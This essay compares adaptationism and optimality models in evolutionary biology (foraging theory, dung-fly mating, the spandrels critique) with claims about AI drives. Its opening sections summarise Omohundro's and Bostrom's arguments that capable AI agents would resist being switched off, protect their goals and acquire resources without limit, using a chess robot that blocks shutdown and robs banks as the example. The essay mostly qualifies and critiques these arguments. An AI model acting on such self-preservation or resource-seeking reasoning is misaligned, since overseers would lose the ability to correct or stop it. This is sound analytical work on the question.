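# Adaptationism and optimality models in biology as a precedent for claims about AI drives

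## What the drive claims and the adaptationist claims say

Adaptationism is a family of views in evolutionary biology that treat natural selection as the main explanation for the features and behavior of organisms. Its opponents, the pluralists, think that constraint, chance and history matter alongside selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Adaptationism* traces elements of both positions to Darwin and Wallace. The modern versions date from around 1930, when Ronald Fisher argued that selection is the only important influence on how traits evolve and Sewall Wright argued for a mixture of causes.

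Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect capable AI agents with very different goals to converge on the same means, above all staying in operation and acquiring resources, because those means help with almost any goal. This claim, the drive claim, covers agents that nobody has built yet as well as those now running, so a handful of observed systems cannot settle it. Biologists have argued over a similarly broad claim for most of a century.

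### The biological terms

A trait is any feature that can differ between individuals, such as leg length or running speed. Natural selection occurs when individuals differ in a trait, their offspring inherit the difference, and one version of the trait leads to more offspring than another. *The evolution of personality disorders* gives some simple examples. Mutations, which are copying errors in genes, keep producing new variants, most of them harmful or useless. An animal that runs more slowly than its fellows will on average die sooner or leave fewer descendants, so slowness becomes less common. Occasionally a mutation helps, for instance by giving an animal better-camouflaged skin, and the new form spreads over the generations and may eventually replace the old one.

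Fitness is an organism's expected contribution of offspring (or gene copies) to later generations. Because it is an expected contribution, a rabbit killed by lightning before it breeds may have been as fit as its sister, even though it leaves no young. Biologists have no single agreed way of measuring fitness. *Different proxies, different stories?*, a study of bighorn sheep, says that fitness should, on most modern definitions, reflect the expected representation of an individual's genes in some future population. It is harder to decide what to count. The philosophers Rosenberg and McShea, quoted in *Values in evolutionary biology*, point out that counting only daughters, or only grand-offspring, sometimes gives a better measure, and that in a harsh season the fittest animals may be those with fewer young.

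An adaptation is a trait that exists because selection favored it for what it does. Camouflaged skin is an adaptation if it spread because it hid the animals that had it. If it spread as a side effect of some other change and happened to hide them, it is useful but not an adaptation.

Finally, a trade-off is a link between traits such that improving one worsens another. For example, deleting certain single genes in brewer's yeast lets a cell divide more times before it dies. *Is antagonistic pleiotropy ubiquitous in aging biology?* reports that 65% of these longer-lived strains have lower fitness than ordinary yeast when the two compete directly, mostly because they grow more slowly.

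### Staying alive and leaving descendants

The claim that organisms tend to have the traits that maximize fitness is different from the claim that they tend to survive and accumulate resources. The two are easy to confuse because, in everyday English, a fit animal is a healthy one that will probably survive.

A standard formula shows how they come apart. An animal's expected number of offspring over its life, which biologists write as R₀, is a sum over ages:

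R₀ = l(1)m(1) + l(2)m(2) + l(3)m(3) + …

Here l(x) is the chance of living to age x, and m(x) is the average number of offspring at that age. Survival counts only as a multiplier of m(x). A year in which m is zero adds nothing, however likely the animal is to survive it, unless the animal spends the year helping its existing young or other kin. An animal that lives for one season and leaves ten young has twice the R₀ of one that lives for five seasons and leaves one young in each. The short-lived animal's advantage is larger in a growing population, because its young start breeding earlier.

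Something similar happens in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. *Beyond R 0* summarizes work by Chen and colleagues, who recorded survival and reproduction in three laboratory strains. Worms of the standard strain lived 14.3 days on average, compared with 18.3 days for worms with a mutation in the gene *clk-1* and 30.3 days for worms with a mutation in *daf-2*. Both mutant strains had significantly lower fitness than the standard strain because they produced fewer offspring early in life, so selection would not favor them despite their longer survival.

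Living longer does not always reduce fitness. Savory, Benton and colleagues (2014), in *Stressful environments can indirectly select for increased longevity*, kept ordinary worms together with long-lived mutants that also resist stress. When they exposed the mixed populations to periodic heat and did not limit food, the mutants had higher fitness. *Inverse correlation between longevity and developmental rate among wild C. elegans strains* notes that long-lived wild guppies also grow faster and have more young. Survival and fitness often rise together. Where they conflict, the fitness claim predicts that selection will favor fitness over survival, and in some species breeding kills the parent.

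The same reasoning applies to resources. On this view, food is worth gathering until the time and danger involved reduce the number of descendants by more than the food increases it.

Adaptationists defend the fitness claim but disagree about how much of it to assert. Even the boldest usually claim only that traits are *locally* optimal, meaning better than any alternative available to the organism. A worm that lived for thirty days and laid as many early eggs as the standard strain would outcompete both strains. If no mutation can produce such a worm, its absence is not evidence against selection.

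### The drive claim

The name comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who defined drives in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" and predicted that they would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. He first listed drives to model one's own workings and to improve oneself. He expected self-improving systems to clarify their goals and express them as a utility function (a numerical scoring of outcomes), to act more and more like the rational agents of economic theory, and to protect both the utility function and the machinery that measures success. The remaining drives are to protect oneself and to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

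Omohundro's reasoning is easiest to follow in a short conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), which uses the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal. It can't play any more chess once someone has switched it off, so it scores any action that allows this very low and will act to prevent being switched off. It will also try to get space, time, free energy and matter, because these would help it play more or better chess, as they would help with almost any other goal. Its goal of playing chess includes no concern for whom it hurts in the process. Omohundro did allow exceptions. For example, an agent might add a taste for retaliation to its utility function to deter attackers, so it would not always keep its goals fixed.

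He also made his own comparison with evolution. Natural selection tends to remove a species' irrational behavior, but only where a rival species is currently exploiting it. He argued that a self-improving AI would instead look for every possible weakness in itself.

Four years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its most quoted formulation. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called it the instrumental convergence thesis. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants as a means. The thesis holds that certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom discussed five:

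- self-preservation
- goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals
- cognitive enhancement
- technological perfection, meaning more efficient ways of turning inputs into what the agent values
- resource acquisition

He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He observed that people have no drive to file tax returns, although filing them serves many human purposes.

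Much of Bostrom's paper qualifies its thesis, and short summaries tend to omit the qualifications. Software that can copy itself may care little about the survival of any one copy. An agent that no longer needs its intelligence may do better without it, because intelligence takes resources to maintain. For example, the larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. An agent without efficient technology for using raw materials may find that more of them are not worth the effort, and one that arrives late may find that its rivals already hold everything.

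He was much less reassuring about a superintelligence with no serious rivals, because he thought an extremely wide range of final goals would then lead to unlimited acquisition. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources to recheck its count, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about to do so. How widely the thesis applies therefore depends a good deal on what the agent must give up to acquire resources.

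### From "would help" to "will seek"

Bostrom's thesis passes from what would help an agent to what the agent will probably do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two and adds a stronger claim that arguments about human extinction or subjugation need:

- **Goal Realization:** several values would increase the chances that an agent achieves its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
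- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those values.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad uses money as an example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, since he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He does want his monthly salary, so he pursues money to some degree. Far fewer people pursue it in ways that greatly harm others, and hardly anyone seeks control of the world. He thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most people find the idea unappealing.

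Omohundro had used the same crime, bank robbery, to make the opposite point. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the chess robot wants money for chess books and tutors, so its harmless-looking goal motivates it to rob banks. The robot cares only about chess and has no reason to hold back, while Thorstad cares about other things and so has several.

Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) gives an even simpler version: if your goal is to play good chess and more resources help, "then you should try to get more resources". This is sound advice for an agent with a single goal. Predicting that the agent will follow it requires two further assumptions: that the agent acts on such advice and that it has no other goals weighty enough to stop it.

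*Revisiting the shutdown problem (2026)* applies the same objection to self-preservation. Even if survival would help an agent achieve one of its goals, without knowing its other goals and how much weight each goal carries, nobody can conclude that the agent is likely to seek survival. This seems logically right, but neither the objection nor the bank example shows whether the agents people build will be likely to seek survival. An AI system might have scruples like Thorstad's, weaker ones, or none that apply in the situation.

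In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) deals with not knowing an agent's goals by asking what would be rational under most possible goals. Roughly, he calls a means convergent if an instrumentally rational agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue it. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he treats every way of assigning the same scores to different outcomes as equally likely. He concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power, meaning the general ability to achieve one's goals, is a convergent means. He also shows that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing something substantive about its final goals, which limits what one can predict from the claim. One can predict more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

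Thorstad distrusts this kind of counting. When he sees an old lady crossing the street, he could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Adding crimes to the list increases the number of possible value systems that favor crime over help, but it does not make him more likely to hold one. He directs the objection at a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about which actions most reward functions favor, but it also applies to Tarsney's random goals if anyone reads them as a forecast of the goals that real systems will have. Tarsney's definition is a fair way to make "convergent" precise, but a forecast needs evidence about where the goals of actual agents come from.

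### What a precedent can offer

Adaptationists hold that organisms tend to have the traits that leave the most descendants, not that organisms maximize survival or resources. The long-lived worms show that leaving the most descendants can mean living a shorter life. So although animals' struggle to stay alive and get food matches the drive claim almost word for word, it is the wrong place to start when looking to biology for help with that claim. The relevant evidence is the record of the fitness claim, including what biologists concluded about survival and acquisition when they worked out its consequences.

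The history of adaptationism shows how scientists stated a general claim about tendencies, tried to test it and revised it under criticism, though facts about organisms are not direct evidence about AI systems. The wording itself caused difficulty, because no single counterexample can refute a claim about "most" traits. Finding one agent that lets people switch it off likewise doesn't refute a claim about "a wide range" of goals. Omohundro's qualifier "unless explicitly counteracted" makes his claim even harder to refute, since a missing drive might only mean that something counteracted it.

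When an organism does not match a model's prediction, committed adaptationists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reject that model and build another, because they hold that knowledge of nature is always imperfect. Pluralists reply that the mismatch may be evidence against selection itself.

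## Optimality models and how much animals try to acquire

Adaptationists build mostly optimality models, and replace them when they fail. An optimality model predicts a trait by finding which of an organism's available options scores best on some measure. Biologists have used these models heavily to study feeding, so they have decades of tested predictions about how much an animal will try to acquire. The feeding models almost never predict that an animal will take all it can get.

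### The parts of an optimality model

*Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (Potochnik 2008) describes how biologists build an optimality model. They decide which values a trait could take, then work out how well an organism with each value would do in its present environment. The model predicts that the most successful value will become the most common, if selection has enough time and the environment stays the same.

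Suppose the trait is how long a bee stays on a flower. The strategy set is the list of options, here every stay from a second to an hour. The currency is the measure that the best option maximizes. Ideally it would be fitness, but nobody can count the descendants that result from each length of stay, so the modeler picks a stand-in, such as energy gained per minute. The constraints are the facts that limit what each option can yield. For instance, a bee cannot drink while it flies, and it may not know how much nectar a flower holds until it lands.

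A model can go wrong in any of these parts. Energy per minute is a poor currency for an animal that is short of protein or at risk from hawks while it eats. The strategy set may include options that evolution cannot reach. Potochnik gives the example of kangaroos, which travel by leaping. Even if running on two legs would serve them better, the early stages of a change from leaping to running would make them worse at getting around, so selection would oppose those stages. A model with running in its strategy set would be right about the advantage but would predict an animal that is very unlikely to evolve.

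According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of optimality models, including the British biologist John Maynard Smith, treat constraints as background that any such model has to assume. In their view, selection explains the trait, given those constraints. Critics think this understates the role of constraints, and some complain that if modelers can revise constraints freely, they can rescue any failed model.

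Sometimes an animal's best option depends on what the others do. A good feeding site is worth less if all the other animals have gone there too. In such cases modelers look for an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no rare alternative can beat once most of the population follows it.

These models leave out genes. In 1984 the biologist Alan Grafen named this omission the phenotypic gambit. (An organism's phenotype is its observable traits, as opposed to its genes.) The modeler assumes that a single gene controls the trait, with one version for each option, and that mutation produces every option often enough for selection to act on it. Real inheritance is seldom so simple. Like a chess player who gives up a piece in the hope of a better position, the biologist gives up genetic realism to get a prediction from things that are easy to observe.

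Orzack and Sober (1994) write in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism* that the usual justification for such models is that natural selection will overcome any genetic or developmental constraints on a trait that matters enough to evolutionary success. They mention feeding behavior as a trait that modelers regard this way.

The gambit can still fail, and the standard example is sickle-cell anemia, a human blood disorder. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist malaria, people with two copies are seriously ill, and people with none lack the protection. Where malaria is common, having exactly one copy is best. But when two people with one copy each have children, on average only half of the children will have one copy, so selection on that gene cannot give everyone the best phenotype, however long it continues. For most feeding behavior, biologists don't know the genes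 well enough to check for a similar problem.

### When to leave food behind

In 1976 the American ecologist Eric Charnov worked out how long an animal should feed in a patch of food that it gradually empties, such as a berry bush. The options are different lengths of stay, and the currency is the animal's long-run rate of gain. Berries get harder to find as the animal eats, but moving on takes time, during which it eats nothing.

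Write g(t) for the food an animal has gained after t minutes in a patch, and T for the travel time between patches. If all patches are alike, its long-run rate of gain is

R = g(t) / (T + t)

As long as the next minute in the patch would bring in more than R, staying raises the average. Once the next minute would bring in less than R, staying lowers it. The animal should therefore leave when its current rate of gain, which is the slope of g, has fallen to the average rate for the whole habitat, travel included:

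g′(t) = g(t) / (T + t)

This result is the marginal value theorem. To get a number out of it, one needs a particular gain curve. A convenient one is

g(t) = Gt / (h + t)

where G is all the food in the patch and h is the time it takes to find half of it. The slope of this curve is Gh/(h + t)². Setting the slope equal to the average rate and canceling gives h(T + t) = t(h + t), which simplifies to t² = hT. The best stay is the square root of hT.

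If each bush has 100 berries, h is 4 minutes and T is 9 minutes, the best stay is √36, or 6 minutes. The animal eats 60 berries and leaves the other 40. It is finding four berries a minute when it leaves, which is also its average, since it gets 60 berries every 15 minutes. If the bushes are farther apart, so that T is 36 minutes, the best stay doubles to 12 minutes. The animal then leaves only 25 berries, and its average drops to about 1.6 a minute.

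The animal in this example wants only berries, yet it leaves 40% of them on every bush. If it stayed until it had eaten 90 of the 100, it would spend 36 minutes at each bush, and its average intake with the shorter travel time would fall by half, to two berries a minute.

The answer does not depend on G. If every bush held 200 berries instead of 100, the animal would eat twice as many but stay just as long and leave the same 40%. Richness affects the stay only when patches differ. Suppose the animal averages four berries a minute and finds a rare bush with 200 berries and the same h. It should stay until its rate there falls to four a minute, which takes about ten minutes. At a rare bush with 50 berries, it should stay about three minutes. It should ignore any bush with fewer than 16, because even the first berries there would come more slowly than four a minute.

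Field experiments support at least the direction of the prediction about travel time. Stewart Calculus, the companion site to a series of mathematics textbooks, describes one that Cibula and Zimmerman published in 1984. They varied the distances between flowers of a wild larkspur, *Delphinium nelsonii*, and watched the bumblebees that fed on them. The bees spent longer on each flower when the flowers were farther apart.

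This result supports the model only weakly, because many other rules would produce it. For example, a bee that rested for longer after a longer flight would also stay longer on each flower. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that qualitative agreement is not enough to show that a trait is locally optimal. The model also has to make accurate quantitative predictions, and biologists have to check whether it fits some individuals better than others.

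### Parker's dung flies

The best-known numerical test of the theorem is about mating. The English biologist Geoff Parker began studying yellow dung flies as a student in Bristol in the 1960s. The males gather around fresh cattle dung, where the females lay their eggs. Most of the females already carry sperm from earlier matings, and a new male displaces more of it the longer he mates. Longer mating therefore lets him fertilize more of her eggs, with diminishing returns, but leaves him less time to find other females. In terms of the theorem, the female is the patch and the eggs he fertilizes are the food. T is the time he needs to guard her while she lays and then to find the next female.

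To measure the gain curve, Parker had to know which male had fertilized which eggs. Parker (2021), in *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two “Seminal” Publications*, recalls that he had no genetic markers for this, so he irradiated some of the males with cobalt-60. Their sperm could still fertilize eggs, but those eggs did not hatch, so he could work out each male's share by counting how many eggs hatched. A male's share rose with the length of the mating, and on average the last male to mate fertilized over 80% of the eggs the female had yet to lay. Parker estimated that males in the field gained 0.23 fertilized eggs per minute of reproductive activity.

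*Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020) reviews what followed. Parker's first model gave only a range of mating times, and the observed time fell within it. A later, simpler model based on Charnov's theorem predicted that males should mate for 42 minutes, but they mate for about 36.

The predicted 42 minutes is fairly close to the observed 36, given that the measurements of fertilization, searching and guarding could easily have led to a prediction of ten minutes or two hours. Potochnik distinguishes two uses of optimality models, and the six-minute gap matters more for one than for the other. In what she calls the strong use, a biologist claims that selection is the only important influence on the trait, so even a small error counts against the claim. In the weak use, the biologist claims only that the model correctly describes the part selection played,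 and other influences may account for some of the gap. Potochnik thinks biologists seldom intend the strong use, since they rarely put much effort into testing whether a trait is exactly optimal. The dung fly result is good evidence for the weak claim but, taken alone, not for the strong one.

A small error also has little effect on an animal's intake. In the berry example, leaving after five minutes instead of six lowers average intake by less than 1%. Selection against so small a loss would be weak, so one should not expect animals to hit the predicted number exactly, even if selection is the main influence on them.

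The later work on dung flies is more persuasive than the single comparison of 42 with 36, because it tested whether the model could explain differences between matings. Small males mate for longer than large ones. Longer matings should be worthwhile for small males because they transfer sperm more slowly and need more time to find and keep a female, as large males win most of the fights.

Charnov and Parker (1995), in *Dimensionless invariants from foraging theory's marginal value theorem*, found a simple pattern in these differences. Let c be the rate at which a male's sperm replaces the sperm already in the female. After t minutes, he fertilizes a share 1 − e^(−ct) of her eggs. Large males have a higher c and a shorter t, and the product ct stays close to 2.2, which gives every male about 89% of the eggs whatever his size. The theorem shows when this should happen. With this gain curve,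 the condition for leaving becomes

cT = e^(ct) − 1 − ct

so the best value of ct depends only on cT. If large males' faster transfer and shorter search times cancel out, cT is the same for all males, and so is the share of eggs that each should stop at.

An early version of the model predicted much longer matings for the smallest males than anyone observed. It assumed that incoming sperm pushed the old sperm straight out of the female's storage organs. Tissue studies and isotope labels then showed that the sperm first enters a separate chamber, and that movements of the female's ducts carry it into storage. A new model with this indirect route fitted males of all natural sizes. The modelers revised the model after it failed, but evidence about the fly's anatomy supported the revision independently of the mating times it was meant to explain.

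The model fits matings with virgin females less well. Virgins hold no rival sperm, so a male's gains rise much faster with them. Under the model, a male that could recognize virgins should mate for about 11 minutes with them and 42 minutes with other females, but matings with virgins last as long as the rest. Perhaps males can't recognize virgins, or the length of these matings doesn't reflect the male's interests alone. Mating too long with virgins would reduce a male's overall gains only slightly, because only about 3% of the females that arrive at the dung are virgins. A male that treats all females alike should mate for 41.5 minutes.

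The theory does worst with matings away from the dung. It predicts that these should be shorter if each male meets virgins equally often in both places, but probably longer if some males specialize in searching elsewhere. Experimental matings without dung last 10% longer, which fits the second assumption. But shorter matings would have fitted the first, so the result does little to test the theory until someone finds out which assumption is true.

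The flies' other behavior also depends on what they would lose by trying to get more. After mating, a male spends about 16 minutes guarding the female while she lays, instead of looking for another. Parker calculated that a male who left immediately would usually do worse, because a searching rival would soon find the female and mate with her. When a rival takes a female, the fight is shorter if she has already laid many of her eggs, which suggests that the guarding male resists less when he has less to lose. The smallest males sometimes avoid the dung, where there are many females but also many large rivals, and look for mates at feeding sites instead. They fertilize fewer eggs there than males at the dung do, but they would compete poorly at the dung.

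### Turning food down

A similar argument predicts which foods an animal should refuse. Suppose a crab eats two kinds of shellfish. The better kind yields 10 units of energy and takes 2 minutes to open, or 5 units a minute. The poorer kind yields 6 units and takes 3 minutes, or 2 units a minute. If the crab has to search for 8 minutes to find each of the better shellfish, eating only those gets it 10 units every 10 minutes, or 1 unit a minute. The poorer kind yields 2 units a minute once found, so the crab should eat both. If the search takes only 2 minutes, the crab averages 2.5 units a minute from the better kind alone, and stopping to open a poorer one would lower that average.

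The crab should eat the poorer kind of shellfish only if finding one of the better kind would take more than 3 minutes. How common the poorer kind is makes no difference, even if it covers the beach.

Andrew Sih and Bent Christensen reviewed 134 studies of this theory in *Optimal diet theory* (2001). They found that it generally worked for animals whose food stays still, such as seeds, nectar or clams, and often failed for animals that hunt moving prey. They attributed this to a hunter's diet depending heavily on which prey it meets and catches, and less on which prey it chooses. If so, hunters may still be choosing well, but a biologist cannot predict what a hunter will catch from its preferences alone, because the prey are also trying to survive.

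### Staying too long

The patch theorem has a more mixed record. Peter Nonacs reviewed tests of it in *State dependent behavior and the marginal value theorem* (2001). Animals usually changed their behavior in the predicted direction, but they tended to stay in patches longer than predicted.

A stronger desire for food doesn't explain this overstaying, because an animal that stays too long gets less food overall. Part of the explanation may be that leaving too early reduces intake more than leaving too late. In the berry example, where the best stay is 6 minutes, an animal that stays for 9 minutes loses about 4% of its average intake, while one that leaves after 3 minutes loses about 11%. An animal that judges time imprecisely would therefore do better to aim for slightly longer than the best stay.

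Nonacs emphasized that the theorem leaves out several factors, including the animal's energy reserves and its risk of being eaten. In the berry example, if each minute in the bush carries a risk that lowers fitness by as much as 1.5 berries would raise it, the best stay falls from 6 minutes to about 5, and the animal leaves 44 berries behind. If instead the bush is safe and each minute of travel carries a risk that lowers fitness by the equivalent of 1.2 berries, the best stay rises to about 7 minutes. If the danger is the same everywhere, the best stay remains 6 minutes.

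So a long stay might mean that the animal judges time imprecisely, that travel is dangerous, or that the model is wrong in some other way. Researchers cannot tell which is right just by watching how long animals stay. They have to measure the danger separately, or change it and see whether the animals respond.

### Fat and territory

A small bird in winter needs fat because it cannot feed at night and may starve before morning without enough reserves. But extra fat can also put it at greater risk from hawks. A heavier bird may take off more slowly when a hawk attacks, and a bird that is putting on fat has to spend more time feeding where hawks can find it.

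Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bird carrying f grams of fat has a 0.08/f chance of starving during the winter and a 0.02f chance of being killed by a hawk. The sum of the two risks is lowest when f is √(0.08/0.02), or 2 grams, where each risk is 4%. If hawks become four times as dangerous, the best reserve falls to 1 gram, even though the bird is then twice as likely to starve.

In *Predation risk and the cost of being fat* (1995), Andrew Gosler, Jeremy Greenwood and Christopher Perrins looked for this effect in British great tits. Farm pesticides had wiped out sparrowhawks, which prey on great tits, in much of the country by the early 1960s, and the hawks later returned. The great tits weighed less in winter when sparrowhawks were present than when they were absent. This was a historical comparison, not a controlled experiment, so other changes over the same years could have contributed.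 Still, the difference is in the direction the trade-off predicts, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that birds store as much fat as they can.

On this explanation, the birds kept smaller reserves because doing so made them more likely to survive. The drive claim lists survival and resources side by side, but a great tit cannot maximize both.

Territory is a resource that animals have to defend. A larger territory contains more food, but the owner can eat only so much in a day. A larger territory also has a longer border and attracts more intruders, and the owner can't feed while it is chasing them. Beyond some size, the owner loses more by defending extra land than it gains from having it.

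In *Weight gain and adjustment of feeding territory size in migrant hummingbirds* (1983), Lynn Carpenter, David Paton and Mark Hixon studied rufous hummingbirds, which defend patches of flowers when they stop to refuel during migration. They put perches attached to scales in the birds' territories, so that they could weigh a bird whenever it landed and compare its weight gain with the size of its territory. Individual birds changed the size of their territories from day to day, and they gained weight fastest at intermediate sizes. Because the researchers tracked the same birds as their territories changed, they did not have to rely on comparisons between different birds, in which the stronger birds might have held the larger territories. Weight gain is a sensible currency for a bird that needs fuel to migrate, though it might be the wrong one for the same bird at another time of year.

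### From "more" to "how much"

These studies support the conditional claim, which follows from the fitness view, that an animal will keep acquiring a resource until getting the next unit would reduce its fitness overall. Getting more may take time, expose the animal to danger, lead to fights with rivals or add to the load it already carries. How much an animal takes depends on these conditions, so the claim gives no general answer. The predicted amount is different for a bee among crowded flowers and a bee among scattered ones, and biologists can check these predictions.

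Optimality models have predicted directions well, but they have predicted exact amounts well mostly where somebody measured the costs carefully, as with the dung flies. No collection of foraging studies could decide whether selection maximizes anything in general. Millstein's *Adaptationism and Optimality*, a review of the book of that name, reports that the ecologist Peter Abrams thinks exact optimality is unlikely and may never occur. Abrams still thinks optimality models can be very useful for finding out which kind of selection lies behind a trait. For example, a model that counted only starvation would have predicted fatter great tits, and the difference suggests that predators select against fat.

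"More resources help with almost any goal" is true of animals in the sense that, other things being equal, a great tit would be better off with more food and a hummingbird with more flowers. But in these cases the disadvantages of acquiring more determined how much the animals took. Bostrom allowed for such disadvantages as qualifications to his thesis, whereas foraging theory includes them in the calculation from the start.

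However, the theory does not guarantee that an animal will hold back. In the berry example, the share of food left behind is h/(h + t), which shrinks as the alternatives get worse. When the next bush is 9 minutes away, the animal leaves 40% of the berries. When the next bush is 60 hours away, the best stay is two hours and the animal leaves about 3%. If there were no other bush, no danger and no other use for its time, the animal should never stop searching for more berries. Bostrom's superintelligence without serious rivals is in much the same position, since it would give up very little by taking more.

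## The spandrels critique of adaptive explanation

When the early dung fly model failed for small males, researchers could find out why by examining the females' anatomy. Many adaptive explanations have not been checked this way. A biologist notices a crest or a habit, thinks of a use for it, and concludes that selection produced it for that use. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin attacked this reasoning in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979), which biologists still argue about. Its title refers to Dr. Pangloss, the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who can always explain why this is the best of all possible worlds.

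In the paper, Gould and Lewontin rejected the idea that natural selection is responsible for virtually everything in the form of organisms. They did not reject selection itself, which Gould said "obviously happens" in *The Pattern of Life's History*.

### The argument

Gould and Lewontin described how they thought adaptationists usually work:

1. They divide an organism into separate traits and look for a separate explanation of each.
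2. For each trait, they propose a use that selection could have favored.
3. If that use turns out to be wrong, they propose another.
4. If the trait still falls short of the best design, they say that improving it would have made some other trait worse. The shortfall then counts as a result of selection too.
5. They do not test explanations in which selection did not favor the trait.

Gould and Lewontin concluded that a plausible story about a trait's use is weak evidence that selection produced the trait. Biologists who look for such stories would probably have found one even if the trait had arisen some other way.

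Finding a plausible use for a trait can be weak evidence that selection produced it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all traits are products of selection, and that an inventive biologist can find a plausible use for 95% of those and 90% of the rest. Finding a use for a trait then raises the probability that selection produced it from 50% to about 51%. Confirming a prediction that holds for 80% of selected traits and only 20% of the others would raise it from 50% to 80%.

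### A cathedral, a sacrifice and a stuffed bluebird

Gould and Lewontin began with St. Mark's Basilica in Venice, where the main dome rests on four round arches. Where two neighboring arches meet at a corner, they leave a tapering triangular space below the dome, which Gould and Lewontin called a spandrel. Any round dome set on four arches leaves four such spaces, with or without mosaics. In St. Mark's, each one holds a mosaic of an evangelist, with one of the four biblical rivers beneath him. The pictures fit so well that a visitor might mistakenly suppose the architect made the spaces for them.

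Gould and Lewontin then applied the comparison to a theory about the Aztecs. The anthropologist Michael Harner had proposed that the Aztecs sacrificed people on a large scale because they were short of meat, and the biologist Edward O. Wilson had adopted the idea. Gould and Lewontin thought this got the order backwards, and that religion and politics produced the sacrifices, after which some Aztecs ate part of the remains. They also cited critics who doubted that protein was scarce. The meat went to people of high rank, who already had enough, and they ate only the limbs. If that is right, eating the victims was a poor way to relieve hunger.

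The best example in "The Spandrels of San Marco" is David Barash's experiment on mountain bluebirds. While the male of a pair was away looking for food, Barash put a stuffed male near the nest, then counted the male's attacks when he returned. He did this three times at each of two nests, ten days apart, once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards. The first time, the males attacked the model and, less often, their own mates. Later they attacked the model less and their mates hardly at all. Barash argued that a rival threatens a male's paternity only until the eggs are laid, so selection should favor aggression before then and not after.

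The results fit this story, but they also fit another. By the second visit the males had already seen the dummy and may have learned that it was harmless. Gould and Lewontin proposed a simple control, showing the dummy to some males for the first time after their mates had laid. Barash's explanation predicts that these males will be fairly calm, while the learning explanation predicts that they will attack.

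Eugene Morton and two colleagues later repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds, a closely related species, and the males did not attack their mates at any stage. The researchers suggested that males of this species hold back because they would have trouble replacing a mate they drove away. That may be true, and they could have checked it by counting the unmated females in both populations. Without such a count, opposite results were both taken to confirm the same theory. The dung fly researchers had much better grounds for their revision.

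### Other ways to get a trait

Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to test a wider range of explanations, and they listed several:

- Chance may have spread the trait. In a small population, one version of a gene can replace all others because its carriers happened to leave more young.
- Selection may have favored a different trait that brings this one with it, because the same gene affects both or because the two parts grow together.
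- Selection may have spread the trait without making the organisms any better suited to their surroundings. In Lewontin's example, a mutation doubles the number of eggs in a species with a fixed food supply. The mutation spreads, but no more adults survive than before.
- The organism may suit its surroundings without selection for that particular form. Corals, for instance, can grow into different shapes in different currents.
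- Selection may have favored any of several equally good solutions, so that the difference between two populations has no adaptive explanation even though each population is well adapted.
- The trait may have a real use that it acquired later. If blushing turned out to attract mates, this still would not explain why blood is red.

Selection plays a part in most of these explanations, so "selection or something else" is too crude a distinction. In several of them the trait is also useful, so an observer who asked only what it was good for would mistake it for an adaptation.

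### Spandrels, exaptations and inherited traits

A biological spandrel is a trait that arose as a by-product of other traits and was not itself selected. The definition concerns only the trait's origin, so a spandrel can be useless, harmful or indispensable. *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype* (Gould, 1997) gives an example from snails. A shell that grows by winding a tube around an axis can leave a hollow space, the umbilicus, along that axis. Some species keep their eggs there, but the space comes from the geometry of coiling.

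In *Exaptation*, Gould and Vrba (1982) proposed that word for a trait that now raises fitness although selection did not shape it for its present role. The trait may have started as a by-product or as an adaptation for something else. Gould and Vrba used the example of feathers, citing a common account, without endorsing it, that selection first favored them because they kept the animal warm. If that account is right, feathers are exaptations for flight but not spandrels, because they began as an adaptation rather than a by-product.

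| Trait | Origin | Present use | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflaged skin | Selection for hiding | Hiding | Adaptation |
| Feathers, on the common account | Selection for warmth | Flight | Exaptation for flight |
| Umbilicus of a snail that keeps eggs in it | By-product of coiling | Holding eggs | Spandrel and exaptation |
| Umbilicus of a snail that does not | By-product of coiling | None | Spandrel |

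A species may also have a trait simply because its ancestors had it. Darwin's example, which Gould and Vrba revived, was the open seams in the skulls of young mammals. The seams let the skull bones shift during birth, but they cannot have first evolved for that purpose, because young birds and reptiles, which hatch from eggs, have them too. Inheritance explains why mammals have the seams, but not whether they began as an adaptation or a by-product in some earlier animal.

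Gould and Vrba argued mainly that biologists had used "adaptation" for two different things: a trait that is useful now, and a trait that selection built for its present use. The difference matters because biologists can measure a trait's usefulness today, but its origin is a historical question. In *Sex and Death*, Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) give the example of some Australian parrots that have multiplied over the last century because they happened to suit farmland. Their traits are useful on farmland, but selection did not produce those traits for life there.

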